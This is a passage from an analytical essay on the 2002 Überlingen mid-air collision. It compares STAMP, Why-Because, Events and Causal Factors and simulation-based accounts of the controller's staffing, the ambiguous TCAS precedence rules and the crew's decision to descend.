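Wong used system dynamics to study how such conditions develop. Jay Forrester created this field at MIT in the 1950s, and its models can run on a computer. They consist of quantities that affect one another through two kinds of loop. In a reinforcing loop, a rise or fall in one quantity causes it to rise or fall further. In a balancing loop, a gap between an actual and a desired value leads to action that narrows the gap. If the action closes a fifth of the remaining gap every month, about a third of the original gap is left after five months (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Delays complicate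 both kinds of loop. For example, a helmsman who turns the rudder and sees no immediate effect may turn it further, and the ship then swings too far.

A plausible model of the night shift, though not one taken from Wong's thesis, would have a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, every quiet night with one controller makes the practice look safer, which makes managers more willing to accept it and staff more likely to rely on it. The balancing loop should limit this, because managers compare the actual level of safety with the level they want and act on the difference. But if they judge safety by the absence of accidents, they see no difference and have no reason to act.

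Experience is a poor guide to whether working alone at night is safe. Suppose the practice led to disaster on one night in a thousand, an invented rate far higher than any service would accept. The staff would still have about one chance in three of getting through three years without an accident (0.999¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.33), and they could then cite those years as evidence that the practice was safe.

Leveson argues in the 2004 paper that a system can drift like this into a high-risk state through a series of separate decisions and adaptations, without anyone deciding that it should, and that almost any small deviation can then cause a major loss. In Zurich, the delayed A320 was such a deviation.

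The drift also involved what Leplat calls asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not change to match. The technical work on 1 July removed the visual alert and the main telephone line, but staffing stayed as it was on any quiet night, with one controller at the screens. Each arrangement relied on the other, though nobody had said so. A lone controller had a better chance of managing if the equipment could warn him and neighbouring centres could ring, and working with reduced equipment was less dangerous with two controllers.

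*Engineering a Safer World* uses a similar pair of diagrams for the E. coli contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, one showing the control structure as intended and the other showing what was left of it. Feedback there disappeared over years, as the province cut inspections and privatised laboratory testing without requiring the laboratories to report bad results to the government. The staffing practice in Zurich had also lasted for years, but much of the feedback disappeared within a few hours. A model of slow drift therefore fits the staffing better than it fits the loss of the telephone and the visual alert. That loss looks more like a badly managed change, which a single hazard review before the work began could have caught.

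### The levels above the control room

In Wong's diagrams, the controller is below the management of the Zurich centre and the management and quality assurance of Skyguide, the company that runs Swiss air traffic control. These higher levels were supposed to set safe practices, issue instructions for the sector work, assess safety and receive safety reports from below.

Missing feedback, a common explanation in STAMP analyses, does not explain the staffing well, because management knew that controllers worked alone at night. Either management did not recognise the risk, which means its process model was wrong, or it recognised the risk and accepted it, which means its priorities were wrong. In the second case, better information from the control room would have made little difference. The BFU wrote that management "tolerated" the practice, which is compatible with both explanations.

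Skyguide's means of assessing the risk were weak. Its safety management system, the procedures by which an organisation finds and controls its own hazards, was new and lacked adequate resources. The company was also new. According to *LINATE AND ÜBERLINGEN*, it was formed in 2001 from the civil and military air traffic services and was majority-owned by the Swiss state, with two federal departments involved above it. The paper compares the collision with a runway accident at Linate airport in Milan and traces both to underlying problems in safety management.

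The merger helps explain why nobody had dealt with an old habit on the night shift, but this does not show that the merger caused it. The BFU says the habit had lasted for years, so a company in its second year would have inherited much of it. With a stronger safety management system, the company would have had at least two opportunities to intervene. It could have questioned the staffing at any time, and it could have checked what the sector work would switch off and who would be on duty when that happened.

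Each level of a STAMP analysis explains something about the level below, but the explanations become harder to test higher up. A second controller at the other workstation would almost certainly have made the A320 easier to handle. A proper review of the maintenance would probably have led to better staffing that night. More money for safety management in 2001 might plausibly have produced such a review, but this is a guess.

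### Recommendations for the control room

Wong's abstract states that the thesis's recommendations agree with those of the official investigation and that several new ones go further, but it lists neither group. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence for the method because Wong had the investigators' report to compare with. The additional recommendations would be a better test of whether STAMP found something the investigators had missed.

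*Engineering a Safer World* does show what recommendations from such an analysis look like, using a fictional chemical plant as the example. Several would have suited Zurich with little alteration:

- Carry out a hazard analysis before any planned change.
- Report any outage of safety-critical equipment immediately.
- Stop production if safety devices are not working.
- Avoid channels for safety messages that depend on a single point.

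For an air traffic control centre, the equivalent of stopping production would be to postpone the maintenance, limit the traffic, or keep both controllers at their workstations until the equipment was working again. Keeping both controllers at their workstations would have been easy, since the second was already in the building.

The book also says that when people don't use an available channel, investigators often recommend more training or a reminder of the rules, when they should first find out why it went unused. In Zurich, a telephone that rang at the controller's workstation, and that somebody had tested before switching off the main line, would have been a better remedy than reminding staff that a mobile phone was available.

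An analysis that finds fault with nearly every link also produces more recommendations than anyone can carry out at once. Leveson acknowledges this and offers no formula for ranking them. For this accident, they can be ranked by when the lost warnings could have reached the controller. Two controllers on duty, the visual alert and a working line to Karlsruhe come first, because they could have alerted him before about 21:33:49 and prevented the conflict altogether. A louder acoustic alert or a faster radar picture ranks lower. By the time either could have reached him, the Tupolev's crew already had two opposite instructions, and no improvement to the equipment in Zurich could have helped them decide which one to obey.

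## Why was there no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS?

In October 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an association of European regulators, published a leaflet on TCAS training that advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller gave them a conflicting instruction at the same time. The leaflet was not legally binding on the two crews because their aircraft were registered in Russia and Bahrain, which did not belong to the JAA. The BFU examined it together with the other texts in force on 1 July 2002, most of which left open whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller.

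### Two controlling components, one aircraft

Leveson expects coordination problems where the areas managed by different controlling components meet or overlap. Checks can be missed at a boundary, as when a Milstar satellite was lost after everyone assumed that somebody else was testing the launcher's software with the actual data tape. An overlap can lead to conflicting commands. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, one pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed that his colleague would do the same. The colleague did not, so the aircraft entered a different descent mode from the one intended.

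The air traffic controller and TCAS could both direct the Tupolev's vertical movement, which made it what STAMP calls an overlap area. Leveson treats the pilot as the actuator for both, meaning the part of the control loop that turns a command into movement. A machine with two inputs would need a built-in rule for choosing between them, but a pilot can choose without one. TCAS could therefore go into service before the rules covered every case, and the gap did no harm as long as the two commands agreed.

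The BFU describes the relationship more as a handover. It accepts that both the controller and TCAS are meant to prevent collisions, but argues that the controller's job is to maintain separation and that TCAS is the last line of defence once this has failed. In its view, a resolution advisory therefore takes priority and there is no contradiction. The times fit this account quite well, because the aircraft lost separation just as TCAS issued its commands. But a handover works only if everyone involved knows it has happened, and the controller had no sign of it.

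Differences between the pilots' and controller's process models made the problem worse. In Leveson's analysis, pilots need to know the state of their own aircraft, which other aircraft are a threat, whether TCAS is working and what it is currently advising. The controller's model includes where the aircraft are, where they are heading and which of them will conflict, but not the current advisories. Leveson writes that the designers of TCAS knew this might cause problems but decided for technical reasons not to send the advisories to the controller. Only the Tupolev's crew received both commands, and they could not see the reasoning behind either.

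### Which conflicts the STPA of TCAS identified

Leveson's STPA of TCAS II starts from six hazards. In the first four, TCAS contributes to a near mid-air collision, to a controlled flight into the ground, or to a loss of control, or it interferes with other safety systems on board. The last two concern air traffic control:

- TCAS interferes with the ground system itself, for example with its radar or radio services.
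- TCAS interferes with a controller's instruction that matters for safety, such as one to avoid bad weather or a restricted area, or it sends the aircraft into unsafe airspace.

She analyses only the near mid-air collision, to keep the example short. This leaves out the cases in which obeying TCAS could be dangerous, so the analysis can't show the risks of a rule in favour of TCAS.

For the hazard she does analyse, Leveson applies the checklist of unsafe control actions to each controlling component. TCAS might issue no advisory, issue one that brings the aircraft closer together, issue it too late or withdraw it too soon. A pilot might do nothing, manoeuvre ineffectively, cause a near-collision that would not otherwise have occurred, act too late or stop too early. She turns these into constraints, such as requiring TCAS to leave the pilot enough time to respond.

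The conflict with the controller is on neither list. It appears only in the next step, when she asks how the constraints could be violated and finds that two sources can give commands to the same pilot. This is to be expected, because an analyst who checked the controller's and TCAS's commands separately against the checklist could have found both acceptable, except that the controller's was late.

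This is a good argument for drawing the whole control structure, but it does not prove that STPA would have predicted the accident. Leveson published the analysis afterwards and acknowledges that hindsight may have helped.

She also considers taking the choice away from the pilot by letting automation carry out the advisory. Pilots could then no longer break off a manoeuvre too early, but the software might. Ladkin (2002), in a technical note written within weeks of the collision, objects that an automatic manoeuvre would take the aircraft, without warning, out of the airspace that the controller is keeping clear for it. He adds that TCAS produced many unnecessary advisories, and the pilot would have to counteract every one that the automation carried out. Leaving the manoeuvre to the pilot was therefore reasonable, but it meant that the written rules had to settle which command took priority.

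### The rules on 1 July 2002

The Tupolev's Russian crew were flying in German airspace, using American equipment and talking to a controller in Switzerland. Most of the rules they worked under derived from those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for civil aviation. ICAO publishes standards in numbered annexes and more detailed procedures in separate documents, including PANS-OPS for aircraft operations and PANS-ATM for air traffic management.

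| Text | Main readers | On resolution advisories (RAs) | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, rules of the air | Pilots | Right-of-way rules do not relieve pilots of the duty to avoid a collision, including by manoeuvres based on an RA | No clear duty to follow the RA |
| ICAO Annex 10, technical standards | Mainly engineers | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA | In a volume of technical specifications |
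| PANS-OPS | Pilots | TCAS assists pilots, who keep "best judgement and full authority" | No answer if the controller disagrees |
| PANS-ATM | Controllers | Once a pilot reports an RA manoeuvre, do not try to change the flight path | Depends on a timely radio report |
| Manufacturer's guide | Pilots and airlines | Follow the RA even if it is inconsistent with a clearance | Calls TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control |
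| Tu-154M operations manual | The Tupolev's crew | Manoeuvres against an RA are prohibited | Ranks the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding collisions |
| German aeronautical information publication | Pilots in German airspace | Pilots should follow an RA, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction | Partly out of date and not worded clearly enough |
| JAA leaflet | European airlines | If the controller and an RA conflict, follow the RA | No legal force for either aircraft |
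| US circular (FAA) | US airlines | Respond immediately, unless this would be unsafe or the crew can clearly see that they will stay apart | No legal force for either aircraft |

Several of these texts warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an RA, but most of them gave no instruction for when a controller ordered that manoeuvre. A pilot could learn from Annex 10 that descending against a "climb" command was dangerous and still not know whether a controller's urgent order to descend made a difference.

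PANS-OPS was the natural place for ICAO to set a clear rule. It told pilots who deviated from a controller's instruction because of an RA to report the deviation and return to the instruction once the conflict was over, but it did not say when they had to deviate. The BFU concluded that ICAO had given pilots a freedom to decide that is incompatible with TCAS.

Controllers had a rule for what to do after a crew reported an RA, but none for the seconds before the report. ICAO told them to provide the same service whether or not an aircraft carried TCAS, and to ignore the equipment when separating traffic. This kept the ground service from relying on TCAS, but it also meant controllers did not plan for what TCAS might do.

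PANS-ATM contained a second mismatch. A controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre as soon as it left its cleared height because of an RA, but was barred from changing its flight path only once the pilot reported the manoeuvre. The Boeing's captain had begun to descend by the time the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, so the rules, read literally, had already relieved the controller of responsibility for keeping the two aircraft apart. He did not know this, and the rules did not require him to stop giving the Tupolev instructions.

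The manufacturer's guide, which existed in Russian and English, was the most explicit text the Tupolev's crew had encountered in training. It told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an RA that was inconsistent with their clearance, and to follow the RA unless they invoked their emergency authority. But it also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. By "backup", the designers meant a last defence that takes over when separation has failed. As the BFU points out, a reader could equally take the word to mean a substitute for use when no controller is available, which would give the controller priority whenever he was on the radio.

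The word "clearance" could also be misunderstood. In the guide's example, a pilot climbs on an RA while still following a routine clearance to intercept a radio beam. The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew took the controller's order to descend as a manoeuvre to avoid an imminent collision. A crew could see such an order as a better-informed response to the same danger, rather than as a clearance that an RA should override. Of the texts in the table, only the JAA leaflet clearly addressed simultaneous conflicting instructions to manoeuvre.

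The Tu-154M manual treated TCAS as a backup in the less helpful sense. It described looking out and correctly carrying out all instructions from air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage suggested that TCAS would help if the crew had no link with air traffic control. Elsewhere the manual told crews to follow TCAS advisories and prohibited manoeuvres against them, but the table of responses was headed "Recommendation to the crew". The manual also told crews to establish contact with the other aircraft before following an RA, which could delay their response.

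The manual specified that a warning from the ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews to terrain, took priority over TCAS, but it had no such rule for the controller's instructions. A careful reader might have worked out that the prohibition still applied when a controller ordered the opposite manoeuvre, and that the crew should at least stop descending. But the crew would have had to deduce this from separate passages during an emergency, and the passage on air traffic control supported the opposite conclusion.

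The guidance from the Tupolev's operator partly favoured TCAS and partly favoured the controller. The Boeing's operator had clearer instructions, which told crews to manoeuvre immediately on an RA and never in the opposite direction. Even these instructions left the final decision to the captain, and the Boeing training manual described opposite manoeuvres only as "not recommended". The BFU found some room for misinterpretation there too.

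### Why the clearer texts did not prevail

The texts with the clearest instructions were the least binding. The JAA leaflet and the US circular did not bind either crew, although the Boeing's operator based its training on the circular. Eurocontrol only recommended the unambiguous procedures in its publications. In 1997 ICAO sent its member states a letter with much clearer instructions on responding to an RA and on training, but its wording differed from Annex 2 and PANS-OPS and partly contradicted them.

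The uneven introduction of TCAS probably contributed. The United States had required it since 1993, and Europe and the Middle East since 2000, while Russia still did not require it for domestic flights. Germany's aeronautical information publication still contained wording from the introductory phase, such as references to evaluating the system. This resembles the asynchronous evolution that Leveson describes, because the rules that depended on the equipment changed more slowly than the equipment spread.

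German law added to the uncertainty by allowing pilots to depart from right-of-way rules on the basis of "recommendations" from collision-avoidance equipment. The BFU notes that this could mean either that pilots must follow an RA regardless of the right-of-way rules, or that they may depart from both the rules and the RA if they think this will avoid a collision.

In August 2002, Ladkin had reached a similar conclusion about the ICAO rules. He found no ICAO procedure that required pilots to follow an RA or give it precedence, and he criticised the impression that they had to, which Eurocontrol's press office apparently shared. The BFU's later review supports him on PANS-OPS, though Annex 10 did forbid a manoeuvre opposite to the RA.

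The BFU and Ladkin disagree about whether the discretion was a mistake. The BFU argues that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than the TCAS resolution advisory (RA). Ladkin thought there was good reason to leave the choice open, because TCAS is fallible and an avoidance manoeuvre can create new conflicts. He cited an average deviation of about 650 feet after an RA, enough to bring an aircraft close to traffic on the next level in busy European airspace, where levels are 1,000 feet apart. He also doubted that any uniform instruction could cover a crew who believed there was a third aircraft their TCAS could not detect.

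Russian pilots seem not to have been alone in treating an RA as advice. Ladkin cites a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that crews in US airspace ignored more than half of their RAs. The figure does not separate ignoring an unnecessary RA from flying in the opposite direction to a necessary one, which is far more dangerous.

### The crew's decision

The BFU thinks that the Tupolev's crew, who had been watching the Boeing on their display, were unsure how the situation would develop and already expected to have to avoid it. The controller's instruction appeared to resolve their uncertainty, because it showed that he had seen the same traffic and chosen a solution.

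To follow the TCAS command to climb, the crew would have had to reverse a decision they had just made. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. This can't be tested, but if it is right, the crew had no fixed preference for controllers over TCAS and obeyed the controller because his instruction came a few seconds earlier. His second call then confirmed their choice, particularly since he reported the other aircraft at 36,000 feet and descending would take them away from that altitude.

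The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision:

- He had high expectations of air traffic control and was not inclined to question the controller.
- He had reservations about TCAS and about whether an RA entitled him to depart from the controller's instruction.
- He did not know TCAS well enough to realise that the other crew would normally receive the complementary command.

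The BFU could not determine which of these reasons applied, or whether all of them did. The recorded remark that the controller was "guiding us down" fits all three. Each reason needs a different remedy. A precedence rule would address the second, while the third calls for better training in how TCAS coordinates its commands. The first might persist even under a clear rule, unless pilots also learn that the controller cannot see the RA.

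Russian rules may have made a descent seem natural, although the BFU does not list this among its reasons. When aircraft converged at the same height, these rules required a pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left to descend, and one who saw it on the right to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The rule did not apply in German airspace, and the crew did not mention it in the cockpit conversation quoted by the BFU, so any influence is speculation.

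Only the copilot questioned the descent. He mentioned the command to climb twice, without effect. The BFU thinks he probably understood TCAS well and favoured following it, but he was in a weak position to insist. He would normally have been second in command, but he had no function on this flight because the instructor was there. The instructor was also the company's chief pilot. No one said that TCAS had priority.

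Training in crew cooperation is supposed to help junior pilots challenge decisions and senior pilots listen. Only the commander and the instructor had received such training, and the instructor was qualified to teach it. The BFU suggests that he could have discouraged the others from objecting by making the decision so abruptly.

The pilots also had little opportunity to practise with TCAS. All the cockpit crew except the flight engineer had completed 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practical instruction, but the practical part took place in an aircraft on the ground, and the operator had no simulator with TCAS. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made only 12 flights outside Russian airspace in aircraft with TCAS, and the instructor had made only four. According to the operator, neither had ever experienced a TCAS event in flight. Eurocontrol regarded theory and simulator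 practice as inseparable because an RA is stressful and leaves pilots no time to recall a manual.

Leveson warns that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule. The Tupolev's crew broke one by descending against the RA, which their manual prohibited. But climbing would have meant disobeying an urgent instruction from the controller, of a kind the same manual ranked among the most important. The BFU accepts that the decision to descend could have looked correct to the instructor.

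Simulator training would probably have made the Tupolev crew more likely to climb promptly, but it might not have prepared them for conflicting instructions. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to RAs in a simulator, but none of their scenarios, which the BFU calls typical of the industry, included a controller's instruction that contradicted the RA.

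## Do other methods explain the accident differently?

Most analyses of the collision draw on the evidence that the BFU gathered, but they disagree about which facts in it were causes. The BFU itself sorted the causes into immediate and systemic ones. The immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against their resolution advisory. Behind these the BFU placed three systemic causes:

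- The aviation world had integrated TCAS poorly, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules.
- Skyguide's management did not make sure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night.
- For years, management had tolerated one controller resting while the other worked.

Such a list is easy to act on, because it is clear who could fix each cause. It explains less about how the causes combined, so readers have to work out for themselves that the staffing made the instruction late and the rules made the conflict hard to resolve. More surprisingly, the list leaves out the maintenance work, which had disabled the visual alert and the main telephone line.

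### The missing risk assessment

In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), a study for Eurocontrol, Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow tried to match each of the BFU's 19 recommendations to one of its five causes. Most matched. Two concerned data for future investigations, such as sound recordings at controllers' workstations. Another two had no corresponding cause in the list. One called for proper maintenance procedures, including reserve staff and timely information for controllers, and the other for telephones that switch to the bypass line automatically. The BFU had evidence to support both recommendations but had not reflected it in its list of causes.

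Johnson used Events and Causal Factors analysis, which the US Department of Energy pioneered. The analyst puts the events in order, adds the conditions that made them more likely, and asks for each one whether the accident could have happened without it. The analysis depends heavily on where the timeline starts. The BFU's timeline begins at 21:21:50, with the Boeing's first call to Zurich. Johnson began at 17:50, when the two controllers came on duty, and found that even this was too late, because the important decisions about the technical work came earlier.

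In October 2001, Skyguide published a safety policy that required regular safety assessments of changes to its systems. A new unit, the Centre of Competence, was to supply the expertise, but staff shortages delayed it, and nobody told the risk manager about the work on the sectors. The written instructions for that work did not cover its effects on the night shift or the telephone links with other centres. Johnson suggests the second controller might not have gone to rest if the instructions had mentioned the telephones.

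The BFU had already reported the central fact, that the risk manager did not know about the work and so could not assess it. Johnson added the argument that this was a cause.

He also gives two details that help explain why one controller worked alone. Zurich had once rostered three controllers at night so that one could take a break. Staff shortages reduced the shift to two, but the breaks continued. Twice before, aircraft had also come too close to each other while a single controller was working in Zurich. Swiss authorities raised concerns, and Zurich replied that other European states worked in the same way. Management had therefore received a warning and judged the practice acceptable, which makes it hard to believe that it simply lacked feedback.

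Johnson adds 13 recommendations of his own. One is to assess the combined loss of several systems as well as each loss separately. He also cautions against overstaffing, because idle controllers can become bored and complacent. Another recommendation is to keep the radio channel clear after a resolution advisory until every crew involved has confirmed its response. This might have let the Boeing's crew report their descent sooner, but only if the controller had known about the advisory, and he did not.

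Johnson accepts that no experiment can show whether a risk assessment would have exposed the danger. Under the guidance of the time, managers were supposed to consider how people, equipment and procedures interact, but it gave them little help, so even a fully resourced assessment might have failed.

His review largely leaves the analysis of the cockpits and TCAS to the BFU. He considers the interaction between controller, crews and TCAS arguably less important for long-term safety than the lessons about safety management. The timing of this accident supports this view, because an earlier warning to the controller would have prevented the conflict. But a controller in a well-staffed centre can also give a late instruction, and the pilots would then face the same choice between the controller and TCAS.

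### TCAS as a necessary cause

Why-Because Analysis, the method Ladkin's group in Bielefeld uses, relies on a counterfactual test. One fact is a necessary causal factor in another if the second would not have happened without the first. Analysts collect facts from the record and link each pair that passes the test in a graph.

Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, applied this test to a narrower question, which was whether the use of TCAS helped to cause the collision. He argues as follows:

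- The Boeing's captain descended because TCAS told him to.
- Without that advisory, he would have stayed level at 36,000 feet, as the controller had cleared him to do.
- If he had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed underneath.
- The use of TCAS was therefore a necessary causal factor in the collision.

The argument is sound. Ladkin estimates that the aircraft would have missed each other by about 600 feet, but the height of the collision implies more than 1,100 feet, so the third step is better supported than he claims. The conclusion is limited, though, because the controller's instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent pass the same test, which does not measure how much each contributed. The test also does not show that flying without TCAS would be safer overall, since that depends on how many other collisions TCAS prevents.

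Ladkin answers the claim that TCAS worked perfectly by distinguishing the equipment from the whole avoidance system, which includes the pilots because only they can carry out the manoeuvre. The equipment worked as designed, but one of the two crews did the opposite of what the design required.

He also finds fault with the design. The aircraft stayed on a collision course all the way down but never met the conditions for a reversal, so those conditions did not serve their purpose. Here a different method did produce a different cause, because the BFU describes the conditions in detail but does not list them as a cause. In Johnson's summary, none of the BFU's 19 recommendations is to change them.

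### The call about traffic at "two o'clock"

Ladkin's most provocative argument concerns the controller's slip in placing the Boeing to the right of the Tupolev. Ladkin first made it in August 2002, before he could read what the crew had said in the cockpit. He asks what an ideal pilot could have concluded from everything the crew had received or could correctly infer, ignoring the limits of human memory and attention. Such a pilot might have reasoned like this:

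- The TCAS display shows one aircraft on the left, and its lights are visible.
- The controller reports traffic on the right, which the display does not show. He has ordered a descent, so this traffic must be at the Tupolev's height or above it.
- A climb could therefore lead to a collision with an aircraft that the crew cannot see.
- A descent leads towards an aircraft that they can see and may be able to avoid.

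On these assumptions, descending could be rational. Ladkin stresses that this is theory and that he does not claim the crew reasoned this way. He argues more generally that controllers often make slips of this kind, and that one slip could give a rational pilot a reason to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory.

The crew were already descending when the call came, so it could only have given them a reason to continue. The argument has some force on that point, because the Tupolev was by then below the height the controller had given for the traffic, and obeying TCAS would have meant climbing back towards it.

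Ladkin also claims that descending was the only choice consistent with all the rules once their exceptions are taken into account. This is difficult to accept because, by his own summary, the German aeronautical publication told pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory. Its exception allowed pilots who had identified the other aircraft by sight to stay on their flight path if they judged no change was necessary, but not to descend against a command to climb. Seeing the Boeing was also of limited use because, as Ladkin acknowledges, its lights gave no clue to its distance or height.

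The recorded conversation does not show that the crew believed in a third aircraft, and the copilot still placed the traffic on the left, where the Boeing was. Ladkin considers his suspicion confirmed, but Johnson reports the BFU's more cautious finding that the call may have seriously disoriented the crew.

Even so, the scenario reveals a weakness that does not depend on what this crew believed. If they had accepted the call, the participants would have held three incompatible views of the situation. The controller would have known about neither the advisories nor any third aircraft, the Boeing's crew would have known only about the advisories, and the Tupolev's crew would have believed in both. Ladkin calls this the simplest example he knows of so few participants reaching such contradictory views through a single input. He wants analysts to study what happens when one participant necessarily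 has a false view for several seconds, or else wants designers to have the controller informed automatically.

### How much depended on timing

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a computer simulation to find out what would have happened if the controller had spoken ten seconds earlier or later, which a causal graph cannot show. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) describes the model, which was built with Brahms, a program for simulating people at work.

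The model includes the pilots and controllers, their aircraft, radars, telephones and TCAS units, and the places where they work. Each person has beliefs, which may differ from the facts, and rules that start an activity when the person holds certain beliefs. Activities take time. The controller has to move between workstations, for example, and his assistant needs about three minutes to find another telephone number for Friedrichshafen. The length of many activities varies from run to run. The program updates the facts and beliefs at every tick of its clock. Users can change the conditions, such as by adding a second controller or restoring the telephones.

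In *Aviation Safety* (2013), Rungta, Brat and colleagues report running the model ten times under the conditions of the accident. They counted any crossing with less than 100 feet of vertical distance as a collision.

| When the controller intervened | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the traffic advisory | 3 | The Tupolev was already descending, so TCAS told the Boeing to climb |
| Between the traffic advisory and the resolution advisory | 5 | Two collisions, two misses by just over 100 feet and one by more than 200 feet |
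| About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | The Tupolev stayed level and the Boeing descended, so they missed by more than 600 feet |

In the middle group, the outcome depended on when the Tupolev started to descend. The aircraft missed each other by more than 200 feet if the descent began five seconds before the resolution advisory, and narrowly if it began four or five seconds after. They collided when the crew disconnected the autopilot just as the advisory came, as happened over Überlingen.

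TCAS had no direct link to the controller, but it could respond to his instruction once the Tupolev had begun to carry it out. An earlier instruction would therefore have given the aircraft more time, and it could also have removed the contradiction, because TCAS would have chosen directions that agreed with the controller's.

The collisions are weaker evidence. The team used the recorded descents of the two aircraft in the model, so the model was bound to reproduce the collision whenever the timing matched. The Tupolev's crew stayed level in the last group because the simulated pilots ignored their advisory, and nobody knows what the real crew would have done. The model also got one sequence wrong. In all ten runs, the controller finished handing over the delayed A320 after the resolution advisory, whereas Rungta and colleagues state that on the night he finished before the traffic advisory.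 With only ten runs, two collisions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent, even if the runs were a fair sample.

Rungta and colleagues therefore added model checking, which works through the possible sequences of events systematically instead of picking them at random. Each sequence took about 15 minutes to generate, and a complete set would probably have taken weeks, so they limited the search to the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity. About a third of the generated sequences ended in a collision. In some of those collisions, the controller had handed over the A320 before the traffic advisory, so the A320's late arrival can't be the whole explanation.

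The count gives likely and unlikely combinations of delays equal weight, so this third is not the probability of a collision. The method allows a modeller to specify, for instance, a 70 per cent chance that a pilot changes a particular belief. But in the Überlingen model every change of belief was certain, and only the durations varied. The results therefore cannot show how likely the Tupolev's crew were to follow TCAS, or whether the copilot might have persuaded the instructor.

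The simulation also reveals little about management, so Rungta and colleagues use the BFU's findings about Skyguide to explain why one controller was working alone. They also write that the regulations required pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, but the rules in 2002 were much less clear than that.

### What STAMP adds

The STAMP accounts of Überlingen name few, if any, causes that other analysts missed. Johnson traced the problems in the control room to Skyguide's management, and Ladkin identified the incompatible beliefs without drawing a control structure. Rungta and colleagues argue that certification treated TCAS like a system that flies the aircraft, when it actually instructs pilots and so overrides the controller's authority. Their argument is close to Leveson's point about two components controlling one pilot.

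Supporters of STAMP can reply that it is meant to organise the search, so that analysts ask the same questions about every controlling component. For example, the BFU had evidence about the maintenance work and made a recommendation, but did not include the work among the causes. An analyst who had to state who was responsible for checking such changes would probably have noticed this gap. But Johnson noticed it with a different method. For this accident, STAMP has a clear advantage over an unstructured list of causes, but no obvious one over other structured methods.

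STAMP analysts could also have missed what the simulation found. A diagram of the controller, TCAS and the pilot has no line connecting the controller to TCAS, so an analyst might conclude that TCAS could not react to the controller. STAMP does include feedback through the aircraft and treats delay as a cause of accidents, but only a calculation or simulation can show that a few seconds decided whether the two commands agreed.

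Different analysts may reach different results with STAMP because each must decide which components to include, where one ends and another begins, and what counts as a control action. Leveson herself described a resolution advisory as a control action in 2004 and as mere information in 2012. Each connection in a Why-Because graph depends on a stated test, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest. Ladkin invites readers to do this with his argument about TCAS. STAMP provides a common checklist of four types of unsafe control action, but no similar test for whether a particular flaw made a difference.

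There is also little evidence that analysts using the other methods reach the same results. According to RVS, Christina Junge presented a Why-Because Analysis of the collision in February 2004, and Jörn Stuphorn and Jan Sanders presented another in June 2005. The two analyses differ somewhat, but this may be because of the information available rather than the analysts. Junge relied on professional contacts because the BFU had not yet published its report, while Stuphorn and Sanders used the report. A fair test would give several analysts the same record and compare their results before they had spoken to each other.

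Clancey and colleagues also sort the causes using HFACS, a classification based on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents. It has four fixed levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Analysts probably agree more easily on these categories than on a control structure they must draw themselves. But categories alone don't show how the controller's instruction came to conflict with the collision-avoidance system's command.

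Hindsight is a more serious problem for STAMP as a method of explaining accidents. Leveson criticises the subjective choice of events in a causal chain, but analysts also choose safety constraints, and once they know the outcome they can write a constraint for anything that went wrong. Johnson accuses the BFU of similar reasoning because it seemed to assume that the controllers' errors must be the result of poor training. He adds that an organisation that has an accident may have followed some of the guidance, and that others may have avoided accidents without following it.

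STAMP partly guards against hindsight in two ways. CAST requires analysts to explain why each action looked reasonable at the time, and STPA requires them to state the constraints before anything has happened. For Überlingen, analysts can also check whether a constraint appears in documents written before the accident. Skyguide's policy of October 2001 required it to assess changes to its systems, so that constraint did not come from hindsight. But the designers of TCAS had deliberately decided against requiring that resolution advisories be shown to the controller. An analyst who includes this requirement as a constraint is disagreeing with their decision, and needs to show that the benefits would outweigh the problems they had in mind.

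## Did giving TCAS priority over the controller remove the conflict?

On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) whatever a controller told them before, during or after it. In May 2004 it asked ICAO to make all its rules on collision avoidance uniform and unambiguous. The rules should require pilots to respond immediately as the RA indicates, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

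Following a resolution advisory (RA) has since become compulsory, a change that *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) attributes primarily to Überlingen. ICAO expects pilots to respond to the first RA within five seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds. Only a few dangers outrank an RA, and OPSGROUP, which publishes advice for flight crews, gives terrain and a stall as examples. A controller's instruction does not outrank an RA.

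The rule also covers communication between pilots and controllers. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says in *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* that crews should notify the controller when an RA makes them depart from their clearance, and return to their assigned level afterwards. Smith and colleagues add that the controller must let the aircraft fly the RA until the crew report that they are clear of conflict. ICAO's instructions to controllers were already close to this in 2002, so the reform mainly changed the rules for pilots.

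In STAMP terms, the rule sensibly leaves the decision to the pilots, because only they receive both commands. They can follow it without knowing why the controller and TCAS disagree. But the rule protects them only if they follow it, and a controller who is unaware of an RA can still contradict it.

### How often pilots follow their advisories

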